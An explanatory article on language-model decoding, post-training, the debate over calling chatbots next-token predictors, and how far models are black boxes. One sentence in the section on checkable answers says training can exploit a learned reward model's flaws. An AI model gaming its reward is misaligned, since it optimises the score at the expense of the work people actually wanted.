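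Top-p came closest to human text on perplexity, but top-k with $k$ = 640 was nearly as close (13.82) and matched the human rate of repetition exactly. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against greedy choice than for preferring top-p to top-k.

### Looping in newer models

Repetition became less common as models grew and their training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. At temperature zero, every reasoning model looped on some responses. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights looped on 76% of them, and one with 32 billion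 looped on 37%. Several ordinary chat models hardly looped.

Greedy choice is only part of the cause of looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which learned from text written by the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while QwQ-32B looped in 4%. In one case, the small model got stuck repeating a fact about sorted pairs of letters. When given the text from just before the loop, QwQ-32B made progress under the same greedy rule.

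One proposed explanation for looping is that a small model may not be able to tell which next step is right. Suppose the training text takes the correct step 70% of the time and returns to earlier steps 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the correct step from four others, it learns to give each of the five a probability of 0.14. Going back still has a probability of 0.30, so greedy decoding picks it every time. Sampling would usually pick one of the five steps, but most of those would be wrong. This is consistent with the finding that higher temperatures removed most of the looping, but the small models still wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B.

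Large commercial models may have the problem too. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. Many newer models no longer let users choose the temperature. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore temperature, top-k and top-p. Anthropic's *migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error for any value other than the default. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes an error message limiting the temperature to 1. Outsiders therefore can't measure how often these models would loop under greedy choice.

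### Reusing keys and values

The keys and values from earlier positions don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of rerunning the network on the whole text for every new token. The network first processes the prompt in parallel and fills the cache. For each new token, it then computes a query, key and value in each head at the new position only, adds the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with all the stored keys. Old queries aren't stored because each is used only at its own position.

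With the cache, the network processes 1,999 positions for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. Without it, the network would process 1,000 positions for the first new token, 1,001 for the second and so on, for a total of 1,499,500.

Companies can also keep the cache between requests. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists prices per million tokens of $4 for new input, $5 for putting input in the cache for five minutes, and $0.20 for input already in the cache. The saving applies only if the beginning of the prompt is identical, since changing one early word can change the keys and values at every later position.

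### Speculative decoding

Even with the cache, the processor must read nearly all the weights from memory for each new token, about 15 GB for Llama 3 8B at two bytes per weight. Reading them often takes longer than the arithmetic, so checking several tokens in one run takes about as long as producing one. Leviathan and colleagues introduced speculative decoding, which takes advantage of this. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model computes its own probabilities at all those positions in a single run.

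Let $p(x)$ be the large model's probability for a token and $q(x)$ the small model's. The software accepts a guess with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$. If it rejects one, it discards all the guesses after it and draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to $\max(0, p(x) - q(x))$. Suppose the small model gives "Austin" 0.6, "Dallas" 0.3 and "Houston" 0.1:

| Token | $p$ | $q$ | Chance of acceptance | Guessed and accepted | Drawn as replacement | Total |
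|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.844 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.244 | 0.844 |
| Dallas | 0.114 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.114 | 0 | 0.114 |
| Houston | 0.042 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.042 |

The small model produces "Dallas" and "Houston" too often and "Austin" too rarely, so the software rejects some of the "Dallas" and "Houston" guesses and replaces them with "Austin". This makes each word's overall probability exactly the same as the large model's.

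This works for any two models. A token is guessed and accepted with probability $\min(p, q)$. If $\beta$ is the sum of these values over all tokens (0.756 here), a rejection happens with probability $1 - \beta$, and the total for each token is

$$\min(p, q) + (1-\beta)\,\frac{p - \min(p, q)}{1-\beta} = p$$

A poor small model therefore makes the process slower but doesn't change the distribution of the output. In English-to-German translation, the software would accept about 20% of the guesses from even a bigram table, enough to make a model with 11 billion weights about 1.25 times as fast. In tests, a small model with 77 million weights made the large model 2.6 times as fast for sampling and 3.4 times as fast for greedy choice. One with 800 million weights guessed better but took longer to run, so the speed-up was only 1.4 times for sampling and 1.7 times for greedy choice.

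If the software accepts each guess with probability $\alpha$ and the small model makes $\gamma$ guesses at a time, each run of the large model yields an average of

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens. This is 3.69 for $\alpha$ = 0.8 and $\gamma$ = 5. The total includes one token from the large model itself, either a replacement or an extra token after five correct guesses. The price is about 1.6 times as much arithmetic per token, because the work on rejected guesses is wasted, so the method helps little when the processors are already fully occupied. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) proves that no method of this accept-or-reject kind can have fewer rejections without changing the output probabilities.

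### Different answers at temperature zero

Sampling explains why a chatbot usually gives different answers to the same question. Greedy choice involves no random numbers, so it should give the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

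The differences begin with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. If two tokens have almost equal logits, an error like this can change which logit is higher. Once the answers differ by one token, their contexts differ too, and so can the tokens that follow.

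A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up long sums differently for different batch sizes. The order of additions for one person's request therefore depends on how busy the server is. Many people had blamed parallel processors for this variation, because they can finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines found that this doesn't happen when a language model runs normally, and that repeating the same calculation on the same data gives exactly the same result.

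To fix this, the researchers rewrote normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention so that additions happen in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The new code was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the code was not yet well optimised.

The fix doesn't guarantee the same answer on different hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors also affect responses. The problem is worst for reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the reasoning that follows and the model's accuracy.

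## Is a chatbot still a next-token predictor?

A chatbot still produces text one token at a time, using the loop described in the last section. Post-training, which means all training after the base model, changes the weights and therefore which tokens get high probabilities, but it does not change the loop.

*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) compares two models on the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The 405-billion-weight base model of Llama 3.1 continues with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and moves on to John McCain. Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same base model, answers that Bush was president and adds the dates of his two terms. Both models produce the right name, but only the assistant's text reads as an answer to a question.

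### Instruction tuning

Developers usually begin with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts with good responses and train the network to predict the responses. The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, but the training program counts it only on the response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y_1 \mid x) - \log P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \dots - \log P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

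Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the response. Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens and the response has three, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The losses are 0.693, 0.223 and 0.105, for a total of 1.022. The 20 prompt tokens are in the context and affect all three predictions. The total excludes the network's predictions of the prompt tokens themselves, because developers want the model to answer questions, not write them.

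After this step, the model is still a predictor in the full sense, because it estimates how a response from the collection would continue. According to Lambert, these collections grew from about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, to about a million for Tülu 3 two years later.

### Learning from preferences

Some qualities of a good answer are easier to recognise than to demonstrate. In Lambert's example, one explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old talks about a "successful lunar landing", and another begins with people building a special rocket. Most people would choose the second, though few could state a rule for choosing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such choices to train a model.

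Developers first train a reward model, a network that gives a score $r(x, y)$ to a response $y$. The scores should predict which of two responses people prefer:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))}}$$

If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the predicted probability is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.313, so training raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's.

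The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The full objective also includes a penalty for moving away from the model that came out of instruction tuning, $P_{\text{ref}}$:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}})$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the section on training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution that maximises this objective has a simple form:

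$$P^*(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The ideal result is therefore the old distribution with each response reweighted by its reward. This can change probabilities drastically. Suppose a good response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, all other responses have a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The good response ends up with a probability of 99.6%. But if it had started at one in a trillion, it would still end up at only about two in a hundred million.

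Direct preference optimisation uses the same relationship to train on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Lambert says it is far cheaper and achieves 80% or more of the full method's performance.

### Learning from checkable answers

For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result, so developers don't need a reward model. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that such a program always gives the same output the same score and uses almost no resources, while a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that training can exploit. The method doesn't work for most open-ended requests, such as writing a letter of condolence, because no program can check whether the result is good.

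DeepSeek's R1 popularized this approach in 2025, which now takes a growing share of the computation in post-training. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3.1, this stage took about 28 days on 224 processors. Lambert, who worked on the model, says performance was still rising when the team stopped.

### The two gradients

Both kinds of training raise the log-probability of particular tokens. In pretraining, the tokens come from existing text, and the program follows the gradient

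$$\nabla \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

In reinforcement learning, the tokens come from the model's own samples, and the reward $R(y)$ determines how strongly to raise them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\Big[R(y) \sum_{t} \nabla \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\Big]$$

The earlier example, in which "Austin" had a probability of 0.844, "Dallas" 0.114 and "Houston" 0.042, allows a direct comparison. The table shows how hard each method pushes the logits up or down, treating the one token as a complete response:

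| | Austin | Dallas | Houston |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text continues with "Austin" | 0.156 | −0.114 | −0.042 |
| "Austin" earns a reward of 1 (average) | 0.132 | −0.096 | −0.035 |
| The text continues with "Houston" | −0.844 | −0.114 | 0.958 |
| "Houston" earns a reward of 1 (average) | −0.035 | −0.005 | 0.040 |

When only one token is rewarded, cross-entropy training and reinforcement learning push the model in the same direction. The average reinforcement learning update is $P$ times the size of the cross-entropy update, where $P$ is the model's probability of that token, because the model receives the reward only when it samples the token. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, cross-entropy training is equivalent to reinforcement learning on one-token responses with a reward of $1/P$ for the true token and zero for every other token. The larger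 reward exactly compensates for how rarely the model would sample the true token. Without it, reinforcement learning barely changes the model in response to a correct answer that the model seldom gives.

The methods differ more on long responses, because a training text supplies a correct token at every position, while a single reward covers thousands of sampled tokens and doesn't show which steps helped. Training programs usually sample several responses to the same prompt and subtract the average reward from each response's reward. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and two out of eight are right, the right ones count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25. If all eight are wrong, each counts as 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

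In *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, McGoldrick (2026) draws an analogy with two chess programs. One learns from a database which move a grandmaster would probably make. The other learns from games it has explored itself and picks the move most likely to win. Both output one move at a time, but it would be odd to call the second a next-move predictor.

### What the probabilities mean afterwards

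A base model's probability is an estimate of how often text continues in a certain way. Reinforcement learning doesn't train the model to keep that estimate accurate. Suppose a model's best estimate is that answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the reward for a right answer is 1, answering with those probabilities gives an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while always answering A gives 0.70. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still wrong 30% of the time. Even with the penalty from the RLHF objective and $\beta$ = 0.1, the probability of A ends up at 0.992.

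A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI measured calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The average gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy rose about tenfold, from 0.007 to 0.074. This result covers only one model, which is now old, and only the probabilities it gave to the answer letters. A chatbot that writes "I'm about 70% sure" is making a separate estimate in words, which can be better or worse calibrated.

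### Written reasoning as working memory

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers also produced today's reasoning models. Writing out their reasoning at length helps these models because a transformer does a fixed number of steps per token. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and attention passes information to later positions only from one layer to the next, so what the 30th layer computes at one position can reach only the last two layers at later positions. Writing a token gets around this limit because the software feeds the token's embedding into the first layer, and all 32 layers can then build on it.

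A model working out 17 × 24 might first write "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68". Both results are then in its context, and it only has to add them. The context works as a memory for intermediate results, but a narrow one, because a choice among 128,000 tokens carries at most 17 bits, while the residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each position.

Writing out steps helped Qwen3.8 with the letter and word tasks described earlier. Lambert reports that scores for OpenAI's o1, the first well-known reasoning model, rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, so each doubling of the tokens raised its scores by a similar amount.

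Because the model reads its own output, a few tokens can redirect a whole response. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. On 120 problems from the AIME contest, the base model got 10.0% right and the trained version 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but inserted the trained version's top choice for the next token whenever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4% and so recovered 90.5% of the gain from the extra training. The average response also grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217.

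The first inserted word was always "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word, with no other help, raised accuracy to 13.2%. The later insertions mattered more, and fixed rules for adding words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce their effect. Making the base model favour its own most likely texts more strongly also brought no consistent gain on these problems. Reinforcement learning had therefore done something more specific than lowering the temperature. It had changed a small number of decisions, and the base model could do most of the rest.

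### The dispute over the label

In 2026, several writers argued over whether "next-token predictor" is a fair description of chatbots. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper calls the claim that AIs only predict the next word "highbrow misinformation", meaning the kind of claim that is rarely false on its face but misleads readers. She was responding to an article in *The Atlantic* that described AI writing as statistically informed guesses about the next word. She argues that prediction is only the first stage of training, and that almost all the intelligent behaviour comes from the later stages.

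Piper's main evidence is GPT-2, a base model from 2019 that she ran on her laptop. Asked who was president in 1880, it continued with an invented story about a president who resigned. Told to answer in iambic pentameter, it continued the instruction as part of a story too. Current assistants do what the user asks, but GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, as Piper acknowledges, so her comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the assistants' further training. Lambert compares a base model with an assistant trained from it. In that comparison, the base model already contained the information about who was president but didn't tend to respond to questions with answers.

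Piper also notes that assistants can write deliberately surprising text on request. A machine that outputs likely tokens can do this too, because surprising text is the likely continuation of a request for it.

One reader replied under the column that language models are next-token predictors at every stage. The reader wrote that fine-tuning "shifts the distribution of predictions" and that almost all the information is already in the base model. The second claim is consistent with the amounts of text used, since post-training for the Olmo 3 models took less than 1% as many tokens as the main training stage of the 7-billion-weight version. The first claim is true but weak, because any change to a language model shifts its distribution, including the pretraining that turned random weights into a base model. The shift can also be large enough to raise a response's probability from 1% to 99.6%.

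The word "predictor" is also harder to defend after reinforcement learning, because there is no longer a text whose next token the model is supposed to match. Boris the Brave's *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* makes this argument and describes the tokens as choices that lead to good outcomes overall. In a comment there, a reader defends the label, writing that people who use it know about reinforcement learning but think many of the models' weaknesses come from the large part that prediction plays in their development. One such weakness is that models do worse where training data is scarce.

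Scott Alexander instead argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that the label describes the task that shaped the network but explains little about how the network does it. Evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, yet someone solving a maths problem isn't thinking about either. He adds that, according to a leading theory in neuroscience, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input, but nobody concludes that people merely predict.

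Unlike Piper's argument, Alexander's also applies to base models, so it doesn't depend on how much post-training adds. The analogy with the brain rests on a theory that may be wrong, but the main point doesn't depend on it. A network could reach a low loss on arithmetic problems by memorising sums or by learning a procedure for adding. We can't tell which from the loss alone, so we have to look inside the network, as later sections describe. Alexander's argument therefore shows that we can't conclude a model is unable to reason just because it was trained to predict, but it doesn't show that any particular model reasons well.

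### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Experiments can test part of the disagreement between Piper and her critics. If post-training only brings out abilities the base model already has, the base model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is right. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is $1 - (1 - p)^k$.

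This measure can reverse a ranking. Imagine a base model that solves every problem 2% of the time, and a trained model that solves half of them 80% of the time and the other half never:

| | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 99.4% |
| Trained model | 40% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in real models. Models trained on checkable answers did better than their base models in mathematics, code and image-based problems when each had one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose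 from 26.1% to 42.5% during reinforcement learning, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so the researchers read the working for the hardest problems. Of 25 hard school-level problems that the base model had solved, 24 had at least one response with valid reasoning. They also found that responses from a trained model had low perplexity under its base model, which suggests that the base model could have written them. This second test is weaker because it used only two problems and because perplexity is an average over tokens. If 4% of the tokens in a response each had a probability of 0.05 under the base model, the perplexity would be only about 13% higher than if those tokens each had a probability of 1. But in a response of 1,000 tokens, the base model's chance of choosing all 40 of those tokens would be about 1 in 10<sup>52</sup>.

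The pattern isn't limited to mathematics. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, tested 14 pairs of base and post-trained models on tasks that require several rounds of tool use, which base models have seldom seen in their training text. In a simulated online shop, the base model of Gemma 4 31B solved over 85% of the tasks within 128 attempts and the post-trained version solved 56%. Post-training had made the outcomes more extreme:

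| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Software helped the base models by giving them a simple prompt and accepting loosely formatted tool calls. For the main comparison, the researchers also turned off written reasoning in the post-trained models, which removed one of the main benefits of post-training.

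Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can teach new combinations of skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After training, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and build expressions with structures they had not seen. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. After this training, a model with 4 billion weights scored 69.4% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after the same kind of training on single problems. These are average accuracies, so they don't show that the base model would have failed if given many attempts.

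*OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on two mathematical skills separately got good at each but mostly failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy also stayed near zero in most cases that required a new kind of strategy.

On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at things its base model could do occasionally. It sometimes adds new combinations of skills, but there is little sign of entirely new strategies. However, the experiments mostly used small models and short training runs, and the method doesn't inherently limit a model to what its base model could do. Each update changes the model that produces the next samples, so a response that was once out of reach can become likely after several rounds. Yue and colleagues expect that larger runs and better exploration might go further. They also found that a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning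 did better than its base model at every number of attempts, so some forms of post-training do add abilities.

Reliability also matters a lot for long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 100 steps without an error about once in 38,000 attempts. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of attempts. The first model would be useless for most purposes, especially if nobody can check 38,000 answers, even though it arguably already had the ability.

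### A new algorithm as a test case

Autocomplete on a phone suggests words that people often write. A chatbot that was only a larger version of this should be unable to solve a problem whose solution nobody has written down. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the cables that join a group of towns using the least cable. "Linear time" means the number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and "deterministic" means the algorithm makes no random choices.

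Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that earlier researchers had a linear-time algorithm that used random choices, and a deterministic one that missed linear time by a factor that grows so slowly it hardly matters in practice. Finding a deterministic linear-time algorithm had been a major open problem for decades. Khanna, Putterman and Song write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with minimal intellectual input from people. They then checked, simplified and clarified the proof.

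The model produced those ideas one token at a time, from probabilities like the ones in this section's examples, so predicting tokens evidently doesn't confine a model to repeating solutions from its training text. Outsiders can't tell from this result how much the later training contributed, because they have no access to the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra and can't test whether it would have found the same algorithm in a thousand or a million attempts.

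## In what sense is a language model a black box?

A black box is a device whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they can't. People who call a language model a black box may mean that outsiders can't see its weights, that nobody can observe its computation, that nobody knows which training text led to an answer, or that nobody can explain the computation in a way a person could follow. These claims have to be assessed separately, because one can be true of a model while another is false.

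### Access to the weights

A closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra is a black box to someone who can only send it text and get text back. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, points out that this is a limit of access, not of the technology. The company's staff have the weights and can inspect any part of the model. Anyone with a large enough computer can do the same with Llama, Qwen, gpt-oss and DeepSeek models.

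Developers who release a model's weights often share little about how they trained it. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases against 24 criteria about pretraining. The 27 releases with open weights but limited access to other materials met 5.2 criteria on average, and the 14 that also shared substantial code and data met 16.1. Part of this gap comes from the method, because access to code and data affected both the grouping and the score. None of the 27 gave access to the training code. Newer releases were not generally more open. Scores fell from one release to the next within a family in 11 cases and rose in six. The first Llama report named its data sources and the share of each, while later Llama reports describe the data only in broader terms.

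Companies have also become more secretive overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average company's score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data and computation were among the most opaque topics. The averages aren't strictly comparable because the criteria and the list of companies changed, but some companies did stop publishing information they had published before.

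### Observing the computation

Anyone who has the weights can record every number the network computes. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, which match those that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives for the 8B model. For the 1,000th token of a text, the main quantities are:

| Quantity | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after each layer | 32 × 4,096 | 131,072 |
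| Queries, keys and values | 32 × (4,096 + 1,024 + 1,024) | 196,608 |
| Attention weights | 32 layers × 32 heads × 1,000 tokens | 1,024,000 |
| Neuron activations | 32 × 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Logits | 128,256 | 128,256 |
| Total | | 1,938,688 |

The logits include 256 special tokens, which earlier calculations left out. At two bytes per number, the residual stream for all 1,000 tokens takes about 262 MB, which fits easily on a laptop.

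Researchers can also replay a run and get the same numbers, provided the software does its additions in the same order each time. They can change any intermediate number, for example by setting one neuron's activation to zero, and let the later layers run as usual. Any difference in the output is then an effect of that change.

Neuroscientists have no comparable access to the brain's activity. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues), electrodes can record several thousand neurons at once, and calcium imaging, which measures activity indirectly, can record about a million in the mouse cortex. No method has recorded over 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while resolving single spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons send). For *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, 12 laboratories inserted 699 probes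 into 139 mice and identified 75,708 well-isolated neurons. A mouse brain has roughly 70 million neurons, so even this pooled map covers about one in a thousand.

A neuron in a brain is also far more complicated than one number in a network, so the counts aren't directly comparable. More importantly, the record of a network includes everything that affects the prediction, whereas a recording of a brain's spikes leaves out chemicals and connection strengths that also affect its activity.

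Anyone who has a language model's weights can observe its computation. Henry describes meeting a neuroscientist whose method resembled his own. Her lab records 64 channels of electrical activity from people's scalps as they read, averages over many trials, and subtracts the response to correct sentences from the response to sentences with a grammatical error. Henry subtracts a model's average activations on text that lacks some idea from its average activations on text that contains it. He can then switch that difference off inside the model and observe the effect. Biologists can silence chosen neurons in animals, but not nearly as cleanly or as often.

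### Recovering the prompt from the activations

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different internal states in an idealised transformer. This holds even though several of the network's operations discard information, as normalisation does with a vector's length.

"Injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs. Take two prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and let $r$ be the final vector at the last token. The squared distance between their vectors depends on the weights $\theta$:

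$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The network is built from very smooth (real-analytic) operations, so $h$ is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a line has no area. The researchers construct one set of weights that separates the two prompts, so $h$ can't be zero everywhere. Random starting weights have zero probability of falling in a set with no volume, and the researchers show that gradient descent doesn't move them into it. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

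The proof requires a finite vocabulary and context, random starting weights, a finite number of training steps, and smooth activation functions such as SiLU. It doesn't cover the original feed-forward block, whose activation function, a maximum, has a sharp corner. It also fails if someone deliberately gives two tokens the same embedding. A follow-up, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025), notes that the guarantee doesn't cover capping gradients or training with low-precision numbers, both of which are common.

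The proof also assumes infinitely precise numbers, and the result can't hold for every prompt at the limited precision that computers use. At 16 bits per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers holds 65,536 bits, while each token in a prompt can carry about 17 bits. There are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible final vectors, so some of these prompts must have the same final vector.

Such collisions seem to be extremely rare in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts in several models, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.620 apart, and the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. Von Strauss found none at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a few at 4 bits.

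Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts exactly. Their method needs the vectors at every position in one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one produces the recorded vector, then does the same for the second token, and so on. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. For 100 prompts of 20 tokens in a small GPT-2 model, it got every token right and took 28 seconds on average, compared with over an hour when trying tokens in random order. On Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, it tried only 0.21% of the vocabulary per token on average. Recovering the prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient method for future work.

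The theorem matters for privacy, because a company that stores activations is in effect storing its users' text. It has much less bearing on whether anyone understands the model, because it also holds for a network with random weights that has learned nothing. It shows only that the prompt is still present in the activations, not how the network uses it. It also doesn't mean that anyone can work out a prompt from a chatbot's reply. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the argument to the full list of next-token probabilities, but a user normally sees only the tokens the software picks.

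### Tracing outputs to training text

For most models, outsiders can't investigate which training text mattered because they don't have the text. A few developers release all of it. Besides the Olmo models, recent examples include *Apertus 1.5* (2026), whose training datasets anyone can download and check. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another such release, which includes training code, data mixtures and a copy of the weights from every major stage.

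OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training text of Olmo models for exact matches with a response. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). It uses the same kind of index as Infini-gram, so one lookup finds the longest match that starts at a given word of the response. It keeps the matches made of the least common tokens, about 23 matches for a typical response of 458 tokens, and shows up to ten documents for each.

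In one example, Olmo solved a counting problem from the AIME contest, and the OLMoTrace tool found the step "10 choose 4 equals 210" word for word in the post-training data. The model had therefore been trained on that calculation, but the rest of the solution could still be new. According to the OLMoTrace paper, a match is not evidence that the document caused the output, and users shouldn't treat it as a citation. A common phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and the model might have written it even if any one of them had been missing from the training data.

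The tool can also miss the real source if the wording differs. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that it did well on code snippets of seven tokens but poorly on those longer than 15 tokens when names in the code had changed, because each new name breaks the match. Searching by meaning avoids this problem, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model with this kind of search. But a text's similarity to the output isn't evidence that it caused the output either.

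The direct test of cause is to train the model again without one document and see what changes. For the Olmo training text, that would take 3.2 billion training runs. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

$$I(z, z') = \nabla \ell(z')^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z)$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the loss on a training text $z$, and $\ell(z')$ is the loss on the output in question. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step on $z$ also makes $z'$ more probable. $H$ describes how the gradients change as the weights change. It has a row and a column for every weight, which would be 6.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries for a model with 8 billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it.

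In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations of influence functions on small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed all the sentences they could find with a certain property, trained a second model on the rest, and checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten results had the right grammatical property. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30%, while a simple word search scored 100%. For facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, the best figure was 26%. Many of the other results were still relevant, such as sentences that mentioned only one of the two names in a fact.

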